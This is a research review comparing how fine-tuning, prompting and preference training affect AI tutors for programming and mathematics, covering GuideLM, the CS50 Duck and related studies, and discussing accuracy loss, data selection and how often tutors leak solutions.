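Ross and colleagues noticed that many forum entries lacked the context of the problem. They required answers to be self-contained, but that criterion would not reliably catch this pair, because the reply doesn't refer to any other source. To catch it, the assistants would have had to check whether the question contained the facts the reply relied on.

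Doctors' summaries have the same problem, since doctors know things about a patient that aren't in the notes. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, tuned a small chat model on summaries by clinicians. In a blind check, other clinicians found 57 unsupported or contradicted statements in the tuned model's output, compared with 29 when the same model was only prompted. The tuned model also scored higher for fluency, at 4.53 out of 5 compared with 4.05. A tuned tutor model could likewise sound more like a tutor while making more unsupported statements.

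Facts that the model doesn't know are a related problem, and the research has centred on them since 2024. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tuned a Google model on short factual questions, such as where a place is. They sorted the questions by whether the model could ever answer them correctly, then varied the share of unknown facts while keeping the number of examples fixed.

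The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it did worse on other questions. A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of facts the model had learned, with K counting the known facts and U the unknown ones. Stopping after five to ten epochs avoided most of the harm, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts. When all training facts were unknown, accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping but 25.8% after 50 epochs.

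Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model learns to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the training answers to other unfamiliar questions.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue instead that new facts damage the memory of similar old ones. They reproduced the effect: accuracy on facts the model had known fell by about 15 percentage points. When they taught the model made-up facts about invented places with realistic names, it forgot facts about real places, but when they replaced the names with random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If the model had learned a general habit of guessing, it should have made errors in both cases.

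A loss term that kept the model's output close to that of an earlier version reduced the fall to about 2 points. The fall was much larger with LoRA.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the guessing explanation. They split training answers into single claims and asked the base model several questions about each claim to see whether it knew it. They then varied the share of known claims in the training answers and asked the tuned models for 500 short biographies.

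| Known claims among those the model could know or not know | Biographies refused | Claims supported in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, yet only the model trained entirely on known claims often declined to answer. Removing half of the unknown claims made almost no difference, so a partial clean-up may achieve little. But the model trained on the fully cleaned data also gave fewer correct facts overall. Both explanations may be right, since Kaplan and colleagues measured lost knowledge, while Becker and colleagues measured whether a model admits that it doesn't know something.

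GuideLM was less accurate than its base model. To explain why, Ross and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on new knowledge can make a model hallucinate more. But GPT-4o surely knew the basics of C before tuning. It seems at least as likely that GuideLM became less accurate because it was trained on answers that made claims about code the questions didn't show. It may have learned to name a likely fault without checking the code for it, even in DCC Help, where it receives the whole program, but nobody has tested this.

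A team could repair such a pair by adding the student's code to the question, if the forum still has it. This keeps the hint and includes the code it is based on. If the code is gone, the team could rewrite the answer to ask to see the loop. A checker should be able to point to the line of code that supports each claim about a student's program.

This takes time. Hegselmann and colleagues report 12 to 18 minutes of checking per summary, though forum answers are usually much shorter.

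### Quality, quantity and coverage

The UNSW group chose a few hundred good pairs over thousands of mixed quality. Two studies from 2023 made this approach popular for instruction tuning, which is SFT on general requests. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues found that people preferred a model trained on 1,000 pairs to one of the same size trained on 52,000. Training a smaller model on up to sixteen times as much filtered data did not improve its scores.

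"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" argues that a model gets almost all its knowledge from its original training, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, 528 pairs may be enough to teach the form of a hint, but they won't make the model better at finding bugs.

*AlpaGasus* (2023) selected 9,000 of those 52,000 pairs. The model trained on them did better than one trained on the full set. It also did better than one trained on 9,000 random pairs, so the gain didn't come from the smaller size alone.

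Later studies found that random selection is hard to beat. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for choosing 10,000 examples from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million. Random selection, balanced across sources, gave average scores of 42.2 and 41.1 on seven tasks. Choosing the examples that the model found hardest to predict gave 34.2 and 30.4.

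One simple method did much better, with 46.4 and 50.5. It uses the model's internal representations to pick examples that resemble a small sample of the target task. For DCC Help, this would mean selecting forum pairs that resemble real requests for help with compiler errors.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five ways of choosing difficult examples for multiple-choice tasks and found that random selection often matched or beat them. They then grouped similar examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the selected data with its share of the full set. Accuracy tended to fall as the gap between these shares grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They explain that the difficult examples came from too few clusters, whereas a random sample covered the whole set.

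Choosing one example from each of many small clusters did about as well as random choice on single tasks. It did better on a very mixed dataset, where a random sample can miss the rarer kinds of example.

Other recent results favour selection. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat those trained on all of it in nearly every test. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared several methods, including random choice, using 10,000 examples for each. Its own method beat the best alternative by only 1 to 3%. On a noisier pool, that method beat training on all the data by 4.89 points with one model and 3.29 with another.

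Much of the disagreement arises because the studies' pools and goals differ. Random choice works when most of the pool is usable and a selection rule adds little or leaves out whole topics. In the UNSW sample, 79% of the pairs were unsuitable or off topic, so a random selection of 528 would have contained about 280 unsuitable answers and 130 about administration. Most of the selection studies also measured general ability, where a complete answer is an advantage, so they don't show that a team can skip filtering when it wants the model to withhold solutions.

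But filtering for hints can leave some topics with too few examples. Tutors may find it easier to hint at an error in a loop than at one involving pointers (variables that store memory addresses), so they might answer pointer questions by pasting corrected code. Suppose pointer questions made up 20% of the programming pairs but only 5% of those the assistants kept. The model would then have about 26 examples of a topic that needed over 100. A team can find such gaps by counting the pairs on each topic before and after filtering, then ask tutors to write new hints for the topics that lost the most.

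## How teachers judged the tuned models

In three studies from 2025, people who teach programming compared tuned models with untuned ones. Ross and colleagues tested GuideLM on errors from students' C programs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Improving AI in CS50*, tested a tuned version of the chatbot for CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course. Lee Solano and colleagues tuned three open models to explain C errors.

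| Study | Base models (release) | Training data | Judges | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 528 forum pairs | 3 academics | Four replies to each C error |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 50 written conversations | 72 teaching fellows | 480 pairs of conversations |
| Lee Solano and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024), Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 40,000 explanations by GPT-4.1 | 4 teachers | Eight replies to each of 100 C errors |

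Developers have since released much better models than these, so the results are more useful for comparing tuning methods than for judging how well a tutor model built today would perform. Such comparisons are also rare. For TeachLM, Perczel and colleagues had only members of their own team pose as students. These testers reported that replies were shorter and that the model asked fewer but more open-ended questions, but they were judging their own product.

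### GuideLM and its base models

Ross and colleagues drew 200 compile-time and 200 run-time errors at random from DCC Help. GuideLM, GuideLM-mini and their base models each explained the errors using the same prompt. Three academics who knew the introductory course divided the errors among themselves. For each error, one of them marked all four replies as true or false on nine properties and ranked them from best to worst, without knowing which model wrote each one.

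The table shows how the share of replies with each property changed from the base model to the tuned one, in percentage points.

| The reply... | GuideLM, compile-time | GuideLM, run-time | GuideLM-mini, compile-time | GuideLM-mini, run-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses few words | +57.2 | +58.4 | +56.6 | +59.2 |
| gives Socratic guidance | +5.5 | +10.6 | +10.3 | +25.4 |
| is over-helpful | −4.8 | −12.7 | −31.7 | −16.2 |
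| is conceptually accurate | −9.0 | −18.3 | −13.8 | −19.7 |
| contains an inaccuracy | +19.3 | +25.4 | +28.3 | +30.3 |
| makes correct suggestions | −11.0 | −21.8 | −20.0 | −31.7 |
| is relevant to the error | −8.3 | −15.5 | −10.3 | −19.0 |
| is relevant to the novice | −11.0 | −14.1 | −13.1 | −17.6 |
| is a complete explanation | −17.9 | −33.8 | −28.3 | −45.8 |

The first three rows show improvements and the other six show losses. Ross and colleagues highlight an 8% gain in Socratic guidance, which is the average of GuideLM's two figures, 5.5 and 10.6.

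The share of replies with an inaccuracy rose by 19 to 30 points after tuning, so the paper's phrase "a slight reduction in general accuracy" understates the change. Conceptual accuracy fell by less, so some of the new inaccuracies were probably wrong details in replies that had the main idea right.

The academics still ranked GuideLM first more often than any other model, for 44.6% of the compile-time errors and 32.6% of the run-time ones. Four equally good models would each come first 25% of the time. The academics apparently valued short, guiding replies enough to overlook some mistakes. Doing so is safer for an expert, who notices a wrong detail at once, than for a novice, who often can't.

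A wrong hint may do more harm than a wrong fix. A student who changes a line on wrong advice finds out within a minute, because the program still fails, but a student who is asked which elements a correct loop fills may study that loop for half an hour.

The academics did not know the models' names, but they could probably tell the tuned models from the others because the tuned models' replies were much shorter. If the academics expected the tuned models to teach better, that expectation could have influenced their marks.

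### How much of GuideLM's gain could be chance

Ross and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and the figures in the table can't come from 200 errors of each type, because every change would then be a multiple of half a percentage point. The compile-time figures all match whole numbers of replies out of 145. The run-time figures match whole numbers out of 142, except one, which is off by a tenth of a point. The academics therefore seem to have judged 287 of the 400 errors, and Ross and colleagues don't explain what happened to the rest.

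On this reading, GuideLM's gain of 5.5 points in Socratic guidance on compile-time errors amounts to eight replies. Since GuideLM and GPT-4o answered the same n errors, only the errors where their marks differed contribute to the gain. Suppose that only GuideLM's reply counted as Socratic for b errors, and only GPT-4o's for c errors. A rough 95% interval for the gain is then:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

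The published figures give b − c = 8 but not b or c. If b was 24 and c was 16, the marks differed on 40 errors and the interval runs from −3 to 14 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The interval excludes zero only if the marks differed on 16 errors or fewer, which seems unlikely for a label as disputed as "Socratic".

The result is clearer when both types of error are combined, with GuideLM showing a net gain of 23 replies out of 287, or 8 points. If the marks differed on about the same share of errors as in the example, the interval runs from 2 to 14 points. GuideLM probably gave more Socratic guidance than GPT-4o, but the improvement may have been very small.

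The evidence for the losses is at least as strong. If the marks for compile-time errors again differed in 40 cases, correct suggestions fell by between 3 and 19 points and inaccuracies rose by between 11 and 27. GuideLM's lead in the rankings is clear for compile-time errors. For run-time errors, its share of first places could be from 25% to 40%, so it may have done no better than an average model in the group.

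These intervals account for chance in which errors were sampled, but not for differences between the academics, who each judged different errors.

The largest gain, in economy of words, may also partly reflect the prompt. The prompt banned code, as in the original DCC Help, but had no instruction to keep replies short or include a question. The academics then rewarded brevity and guiding questions. Adding a sentence such as "Reply in at most three sentences and end with a question" might have brought GPT-4o much closer to GuideLM with almost no extra work, but the study didn't test this.

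Ross and colleagues would prefer to prompt the model and give it relevant course material rather than change its weights, partly because a team has to repeat the tuning for every new base model.

### Fifty conversations at Harvard

Liu and colleagues at Harvard did compare tuning with better prompts. Their chatbot, the CS50 Duck, had a system prompt of nearly 1,000 tokens but often gave too much help anyway. They compared four versions:

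- V0 used the existing prompt.
- V1 used a new prompt that told the model not to diagnose errors in the student's code, but to encourage the student and ask leading questions.
- V2 used few-shot prompting, with four example exchanges in the system prompt.
- V3 was a model tuned for five epochs on 50 example conversations.

In the summer of 2024, 29 teaching fellows compared V0's and V1's first replies to 50 real student questions. They preferred V1 by 54% to 41% when students asked for code, but V0 by 53% to 46% when students wanted help with debugging. Fellows with at least two semesters of experience preferred V1 for debugging too, by 52% to 46%.

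The fellows were split, according to their comments, because some thought V0 did the student's thinking, while others thought V1 gave too little direction to a student who was stuck. The team concluded that a system prompt alone has limits. But V1's ban on diagnosing errors was extreme, and the team didn't report testing a more moderate prompt without examples.

In the 50 conversations for V3, the tutor politely declined to write code, guided students who were debugging, and gave informative answers to questions about concepts. The model could therefore learn when to give an answer and when to withhold it. Most of the conversations had a single exchange, but seven had two to five.

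In the autumn, 72 teaching fellows at Harvard and Yale made 480 comparisons between V0, V2 and V3. Each conversation opened with a question typical of those past students had asked. The fellows then wrote the student's follow-up messages to each of two versions and chose the better version. All three versions used GPT-4o mini because the team couldn't yet tune GPT-4o, the larger model behind the live chatbot. The study therefore doesn't show whether the tuned small model would have beaten the one students were using.

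The fellows preferred V2 and V3 to V0 about 60% of the time. V3 did slightly better than V2, but the difference was too small to rank them. The team calculated Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a score, and the 95% intervals for V2 and V3 overlapped.

If the 480 comparisons were evenly divided, each pair of versions was compared 160 times. A 60% win rate then has a 95% confidence interval of about 52 to 68%, so both new versions were probably better than V0. If fellows truly preferred V2 or V3 over the other 53% of the time, a study would need about 2,200 comparisons of those two versions to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

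As far as this experiment shows, four examples in the prompt worked as well as 50 in the training data. The prompt examples add to the cost of every request, which matters for a chatbot that had answered about 10 million messages. But a team can copy them into a new model's prompt in minutes, while fine-tuning would have to be repeated.

V2 and V3 also seem to have included V1's changes to the prompt, and the second round had no V1 for comparison. Some of their advantage over V0 may therefore come from the new instructions.

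The fellows chose the better tutor overall and did not mark correctness separately, so the experiment can't show whether tuning made the model less accurate. One fellow thought V3 was better for active learning but that V0 "seems to have better feedback". Others found V3 too wordy in some conversations or too quick to give complete answers. Tuning on good examples evidently doesn't guarantee replies as short as GuideLM's.

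### Three open models trained on GPT-4.1's explanations

Lee Solano and colleagues had far more training data. Between September 2023 and February 2025, students asked DCC Help to explain about 230,000 errors. The researchers sampled 40,000 of them from the first two terms, limiting the number from each week so that the busy weeks before deadlines wouldn't dominate. They then had GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, explain each error.

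The prompt specified three parts for the reply: a sentence explaining the error message without jargon, one or two sentences on possible causes in the student's code, and one or two sentences of hints. The reply also had to be short and friendly, without a solution in code.

The team trained each open model on these explanations for one epoch, using low-rank adapters on a compressed copy of the base model, which let them train on a single graphics card. The errors used for testing came from later terms. In the test, the tuned and untuned models all received the same three-part prompt, so the untuned models were also clearly told to be brief and give hints.

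The table shows how many of each model's 100 replies met each criterion, according to the teachers. "Selective" means the reply contains nothing incorrect or irrelevant. The last column shows the average rank, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The eighth set of replies, which the table omits, came from the original DCC Help.

| Model | Correct | Selective | Complete | No solution | No over-help | Socratic | Average place |
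|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 67 | 45 | 58 | 65 | 73 | 45 | 6.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 88 | 78 | 71 | 85 | 87 | 56 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 74 | 61 | 59 | 86 | 86 | 50 | 5.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 89 | 84 | 77 | 84 | 92 | 65 | 4.12 |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 92 | 82 | 78 | 81 | 90 | 62 | 3.62 |
| Qwen3-32B, tuned | 92 | 85 | 79 | 91 | 90 | 60 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 90 | 87 | 82 | 95 | 65 | 3.09 |

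Tuning made the two small models clearly more correct. By the same interval formula, correctness rose by at least 8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and at least 3 for Qwen3-4B, even in the least favourable case, where the tuned and untuned versions never failed on the same error. Ratings from three model judges, which had to be unanimous, showed the same pattern on 8,000 errors. The share of replies rated correct rose from 48% to 84% for Llama and from 70% to 86% for Qwen3-4B.

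Qwen3-32B had little to gain because it was already as correct as GPT-4.1. Its average rank hardly changed, and the teachers preferred the untuned version in 54% of direct comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Open-Source Models as a Viable Alternative to Proprietary LLMs*, the 2026 conference version of the study, also reports smaller gains for the larger model.

The "No solution" column is consistent with the earlier argument that SFT moves a model towards the habits in its training answers. GPT-4.1 gave away the solution in 18% of its test replies, and presumably at a similar rate in the training data. After tuning, Llama's rate fell from 35% to 15% and Qwen3-4B's rose from 14% to 16%, so both ended close to GPT-4.1's. Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 19% to 9%, half of GPT-4.1's. The difference between Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 is borderline statistically significant, and the teachers agreed only moderately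 on what counts as a solution.

These are good results for models that a university can run itself, without sending students' code to an outside company. The study shows that SFT can teach a weaker model to explain errors the way a stronger model does. But no tutor wrote the training answers, so the study doesn't show whether the same method works with answers from human tutors.

### Whether hinting costs accuracy

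GuideLM became less accurate as it gave more guidance, while the small open models improved in both accuracy and guidance. Ross and colleagues write in their discussion that it is unclear whether the loss of accuracy is inherent, but in their conclusion they refer to "inherent trade-offs".

A study of mathematics tutoring provides stronger evidence. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B in three ways. Each version tutored a simulated student, and a model judge checked whether the tutor gave away the solution. The researchers also tested how well each version could solve problems itself on two standard sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (harder problems).

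| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Conversations in which it gave away the solution | GSM8K problems solved | MATH500 problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.3% | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| SFT | 36.0% | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| Preference training | 35.6% | 87.0% | 76.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.3% | 86.1% | 73.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model worse at mathematics, even though the training data contained only conversations that model judges had accepted as good tutoring. SFT also didn't reduce the number of solutions the model gave away. Preference training preserved the model's accuracy, but this is only a small point in its favor because it barely changed how the model taught.

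In reinforcement learning, the model held whole conversations with the simulated student and received a score for each one. The score depended on whether the student could then solve the problem, but if any judge rejected the tutoring, the model received a fixed penalty instead. The resulting tutor seldom gave away a solution and lost less than 2 points on either test, so a model can learn to withhold solutions without becoming much worse at solving problems.

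Solving a problem and finding a student's mistake are different skills, though, so a single accuracy figure can miss differences between models. On another test in the same study, the SFT version was much worse than the untuned model at judging whether a student's solution was correct (0.27 compared with 0.63, where 1 is perfect) but slightly better at locating the first mistake (0.45 compared with 0.39).

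In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) compared existing models and concluded that skill in the subject trades off against skill in teaching. One of their examples is a later version of SocraticLM, which solved 73% of the GSM8K problems, while the specialised mathematics model it was built on solved 88%. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the same two models on the same problems and got 84.4% and 89.3% respectively, so the size of the loss depends a lot on how researchers run the test.

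Google's LearnLM 1.5 Pro was an exception to the trade-off in *MathTutorBench*. It solved 94% of the problems, more than any other model, and shared the top score for guiding students in short conversations. This shows that one model can be good at both, although Google has much more training data and computing power than a university course.

Tuning can't remove a separate trade-off, which *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of research on tutor models, describes as a conflict between solving the problem and teaching the student. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the penalty for bad tutoring, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, and the simulated student's success rate rose by 36.2 points. With a strong penalty, the tutor gave it away in 5.4%, and the success rate rose by 21.2 points. Students who have seen the answer will get it right more often,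 so withholding it lowers their immediate success even if the tutor makes no mistakes.

### Why GuideLM lost accuracy

Part of the fall in completeness and correct suggestions may come from how the academics marked hints. A hint leaves out the decisive step, so a strict marker could call it an incomplete explanation. Ross and colleagues also counted a suggestion as correct only if it enabled the student to solve the problem, so a true but vague hint could fail. The marking can't explain the rise in inaccuracies, because shorter replies make fewer claims and should contain fewer wrong ones.

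The short replies may also have caused errors because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini write their replies without a separate reasoning stage. In a two-sentence hint, such a model has to settle on a fault almost immediately, whereas a longer reply lets it work through the program first. Lee Solano and colleagues' training answers named possible causes before giving hints, and the researchers intended the naming of causes to serve as a reasoning step.

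*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that training examples should include reasoning. Training tutor models on students' misconceptions improved the models' overall accuracy. When the examples contained only final answers, the models didn't learn the misconceptions at all. A forum tutor's reply resembles these answer-only examples, because the tutor has found the fault but usually writes only the hint.

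The training questions were also unlike the input GuideLM received in the test. Many forum posts lacked the code, so GuideLM may not have learned to base its hints on the program and error report that DCC Help sends. It lost more accuracy on run-time errors. This may be because the input for those errors also includes the values of variables, which makes it least like a forum post, but run-time errors are also harder to explain. Lee Solano and colleagues trained their three models on the same kind of input as in the test, and none became less correct.

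Another possibility is that GPT-4o was better at explaining errors than the tutors whose answers it learned to imitate. This fits the open models' results. The two that were weaker than GPT-4.1 improved by imitating it, and the one that was equally correct stayed the same. But the quality of the tutors' answers can't be the whole explanation. If it were, GPT-4o mini should have lost less than GPT-4o from imitating the same tutors, because it is the weaker model, but it lost more on all six measures of correctness, relevance and completeness.

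The training settings may matter as much as the data. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools under two settings, then tested its older abilities, such as writing code and recalling facts. The model trained with smaller weight changes and fewer examples at each step scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the older abilities.

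If the same holds for tutoring, a gentler training run might have kept much of GPT-4o's accuracy. Ross and colleagues don't report their settings, so readers can't tell how aggressive their training was. Training was cheap enough to try several settings.

Fitting a tutor's style can also cause errors even if every training answer is correct. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove this for a simple model that chooses between two answers, each of which it can word in several ways. The model picks the wording with the highest score, which is the sum of a score for the answer and a bonus for the wording. For answers A and B, the choice depends on:

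D = (score of A − score of B) + (largest wording bonus for A − largest wording bonus for B)

The model chooses A if D is above zero and B if it is below. Suppose A is "the fault is in the loop" and B is "a variable has no starting value". For a program where B is right, the scores differ by −0.3, so the model would choose B if wording had no effect. But if tutors nearly always write "Check your loop" for loop faults and word the other diagnosis in many ways, training might give the best wording of A a bonus of 0.8 and the best wording of B only 0.2. D would then be −0.3 + (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, and the model would wrongly choose A.

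Liang and colleagues start with a model that makes no mistakes. They show that, under certain conditions, SFT on correct answers makes it get some inputs wrong for at least part of training. Reinforcement learning that rewards the right answer in any wording causes no such errors. Their model is far simpler than GPT-4o, so the proof doesn't show that this happened to GuideLM. But tutors' favourite phrases are the kind of data that could cause the problem.

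Only GuideLM became less accurate. The most likely causes seem to be its input format and its room for reasoning, because it differed from the open models in both. But the studies also used different base models, amounts of data and authors for the answers, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

Teams can guard against the loss without knowing its cause. They can put one known bug in each of several working student programs and check whether the tuned model's hints point to the bug as often as the base model's do. They should do this before asking teachers which model they prefer, since the academics preferred GuideLM despite its errors.

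## Whether the tutor keeps to hints through a conversation

Both UNSW evaluations of tuned models were based on single replies. But students write back, and a solution given later in the conversation can make the earlier hints pointless. At Harvard, Liu and colleagues had teaching fellows hold whole conversations with a tuned model, but the fellows chose which tutor was better and didn't count solutions.

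SFT can make a solution such as "Start `i` at 0" rare but can't rule it out, because the formula that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Having the software always pick the most probable token doesn't help, because a message that produces a solution once will then produce it every time. A guarantee against solutions has to come from outside the model, for example from a program that blocks certain replies before the student sees them.

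### How a small leak rate adds up

A leak is a reply that reveals a solution the tutor was meant to withhold. If each reply leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in n replies is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tutor gives away the solution in 3% of its replies, independently of one another, it will do so at least once in 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, of 20-reply conversations, even though it would look excellent in a test of single replies. To bring that figure down to 5%, it could give away the solution in only about one reply in 390.

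Replies in the same conversation share a student and a bug, so they aren't independent. Without assuming independence, a 3% leak rate per reply means that between 3% and 60% of 20-reply conversations contain a leak. The share is 3% if a few conversations leak in every reply and the rest never leak, and 60% if no conversation leaks more than once.

### Code in CS50's logs

The logs of the CS50 Duck give some idea of what happens in real conversations. The Duck had a long system prompt that told it not to write solutions, but no tuning. Liu and colleagues searched about 10 million messages from 1.3 million conversations for code blocks (passages the model formats as C or Python) and found them in 22% of the messages and 48% of the conversations.

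If every conversation had the average length of about 7.5 messages and the replies were independent, about 84% of conversations (1 − 0.78^7.5) would have contained code. The observed share is much lower, which suggests that code blocks are concentrated in some conversations. This could happen if some students ask for code repeatedly while others ask questions that don't call for it, such as what a compiler does.

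Uneven conversation lengths could also explain the gap. If two thirds of the conversations had one reply and the rest had about 20, independent replies would produce the observed 48%. Liu and colleagues don't report how the lengths varied, so the logs aren't enough to show that code blocks cluster.

A code block may show an example on another problem or repeat the student's own line instead of giving a solution. But Liu and colleagues found that replies offering "a basic example" often contained a full answer to the student's question. Counting code blocks also misses solutions written in plain words, so the true rate of leaked solutions could be higher or lower than 22%.

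In the logs, code appeared in 20% of messages and 44% of conversations while the course used GPT-4, and in 25% and 56% after it moved to GPT-4o. The students and assignments may also have differed between the two periods, but a team can't assume that a prompt will work as well with the next model.

### What single answers leave out

By the fifth turn, the model's input contains several student messages and several of its own replies, unlike any of the 528 UNSW training pairs. If the model helped too much in its second reply, it has to continue a conversation that already includes that help.

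The pairs also don't show what a tutor does when a student rejects a hint and asks for the code again. With no example to follow, the model probably falls back on its earlier training, which taught it to satisfy users. The second request also makes it much clearer than the first that the student wants a solution.

Training on whole conversations doesn't necessarily stop a tutor from giving away solutions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their SFT model on complete conversations, and it still gave away the solution in 36% of its own conversations.

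Teams also have to decide when a tutor should give the answer. One widely used prompt for generating tutoring conversations lets the tutor give the solution once the student has failed several times. This may be good teaching, but anyone counting leaked answers needs to know the rule, or they will record an allowed answer as a failure.

### Students on an unusual but valid path

A student with the array program might leave the loop unchanged and write `int numbers[10] = {0};`, which sets every element to 0 at the start. If the assignment allows this, a good tutor would help the student finish the idea. A model trained on many answers about loops might instead send the student back to the loop.

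*MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) tested this kind of situation on 150 programming problems. Each problem had three valid solutions, ranging from a simple but slow one to the most efficient one. A simulated student proposed one of them, with either sound or flawed reasoning. A model judge then checked whether the tutor's next reply supported that approach, gave advice that fits any approach, or pointed to a different solution. Four untuned models supported the student's approach or gave general advice in only 28 to 59% of conversations, depending on the model and the set-up.

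In one example, the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The student suggests comparing each number with all the later ones, which works. Llama 3.3 responds that this would be slow and follows with a question about how to store the numbers already seen, so that the program can look up the missing one in constant time. The reply contains no code and doesn't name the algorithm, as the system prompt required, but it describes the key idea of the efficient solution before the student has finished the simple one.

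Cen and Sonkar then trained Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, on about 640 generated conversations. In each one, the tutor first asked about the student's approach, then supported it, and suggested a more efficient one only after the student finished. The researchers trained three versions, which differed in whether the prompt listed the problem's known solutions. The table's last two columns give an average score for what the tutor did after the student finished: 1 for pointing to a more efficient solution, −1 for a less efficient one and 0 for neither.

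| Version | Solutions listed in the prompt | Supported the student, sound reasoning | Supported the student, flawed reasoning | Next-solution score, sound reasoning | Next-solution score, flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | No | 51% | 42% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| SFT1 | No | 61% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| SFT2 | In training only | 52% | 61% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| SFT3 | In training and use | 57% | 62% | 0.94 | 0.90 |

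Tuning helped, most clearly when the student's reasoning was flawed. The tutor supported the student in every training conversation, but the tuned models still steered students away in 38 to 48% of cases. Each test used only 30 problems, repeated with three random splits, so the small differences between the three versions could be due to chance.

The jump to 0.94 is too large for that to explain. SFT2 was trained with the list of solutions but did not have it when replying, and it scored no better than SFT1. The gain therefore came from having the list while replying. A course team can easily add such a list to a prompt, because the instructor already knows the usual solutions.

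These results come from scripted students, and the same model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote the students' ideas and the training replies and judged the tutors. MUSE also doesn't test single-answer training. Training on conversations written specifically to teach this behaviour only partly worked, so training on forum answers is unlikely to do better.

### Training on pairs of replies

Preference training adds the bad examples that SFT lacks. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a student's message with a preferred reply, such as a hint, and a rejected one, such as a solution. It reduces this loss:

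L = −log σ(β × [log(π(hint) / π₀(hint)) − log(π(solution) / π₀(solution))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the copy.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the hint, the loss falls to 0.659. If it also halves the probability of the solution, the loss falls to 0.626. SFT would reward only the first change. But DPO still leaves the solution with some probability, so, like SFT, it makes hints more likely without guaranteeing them.

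*Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. GPT-4 played both student and tutor in biology conversations that averaged about eight rounds. It labelled each tutor message with the tutor's assessment of the student, its chosen action and the stage of the problem. The researchers trained an SFT model on 600 conversations and had it reply to further student messages. When the SFT model's labels differed from GPT-4's, they used the two replies as a pair for preference training, with GPT-4's reply marked as preferred.

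With Llama 3.1 as the base model, the SFT model matched about 75% of GPT-4's labels in the first round but only 60% in the eighth, while the preference-trained models stayed near 75%. This suggests that preference training helps in later turns, but matching labels doesn't directly measure whether the tutor withholds solutions. The preference-trained models had also learned from 600 extra conversations, and Sonkar and colleagues report no SFT model trained on all 1,200.

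They also compared hints and solutions directly, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Higher perplexity means the model is less likely to write the text. For Llama, SFT raised the perplexity of direct solutions from 2.04 to 2.44, and DPO then raised it only to 2.45, so SFT accounted for almost all of the increase.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored possible tutor replies to pupils' mathematics mistakes and built pairs from the scores:

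score = λ × (predicted chance that the student answers correctly next) + (1 − λ) × (teaching quality)

One model predicted the student's answer, and GPT-4o rated the teaching quality from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the researchers paired two replies if their scores differed by more than 0.1. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies and then applied DPO.

For comparison, they trained another copy by SFT on the human tutors' replies in MathDial. GPT-4o classified 10% of this copy's replies as giving the final answer, compared with 6% for the untuned model and 3% for the human tutors. Its overall teaching score fell from 7.20 to 4.73 out of 10. Many of the human replies were short and just told the student to try again, so the result fits the earlier finding that unselected tutor answers make poor training data.

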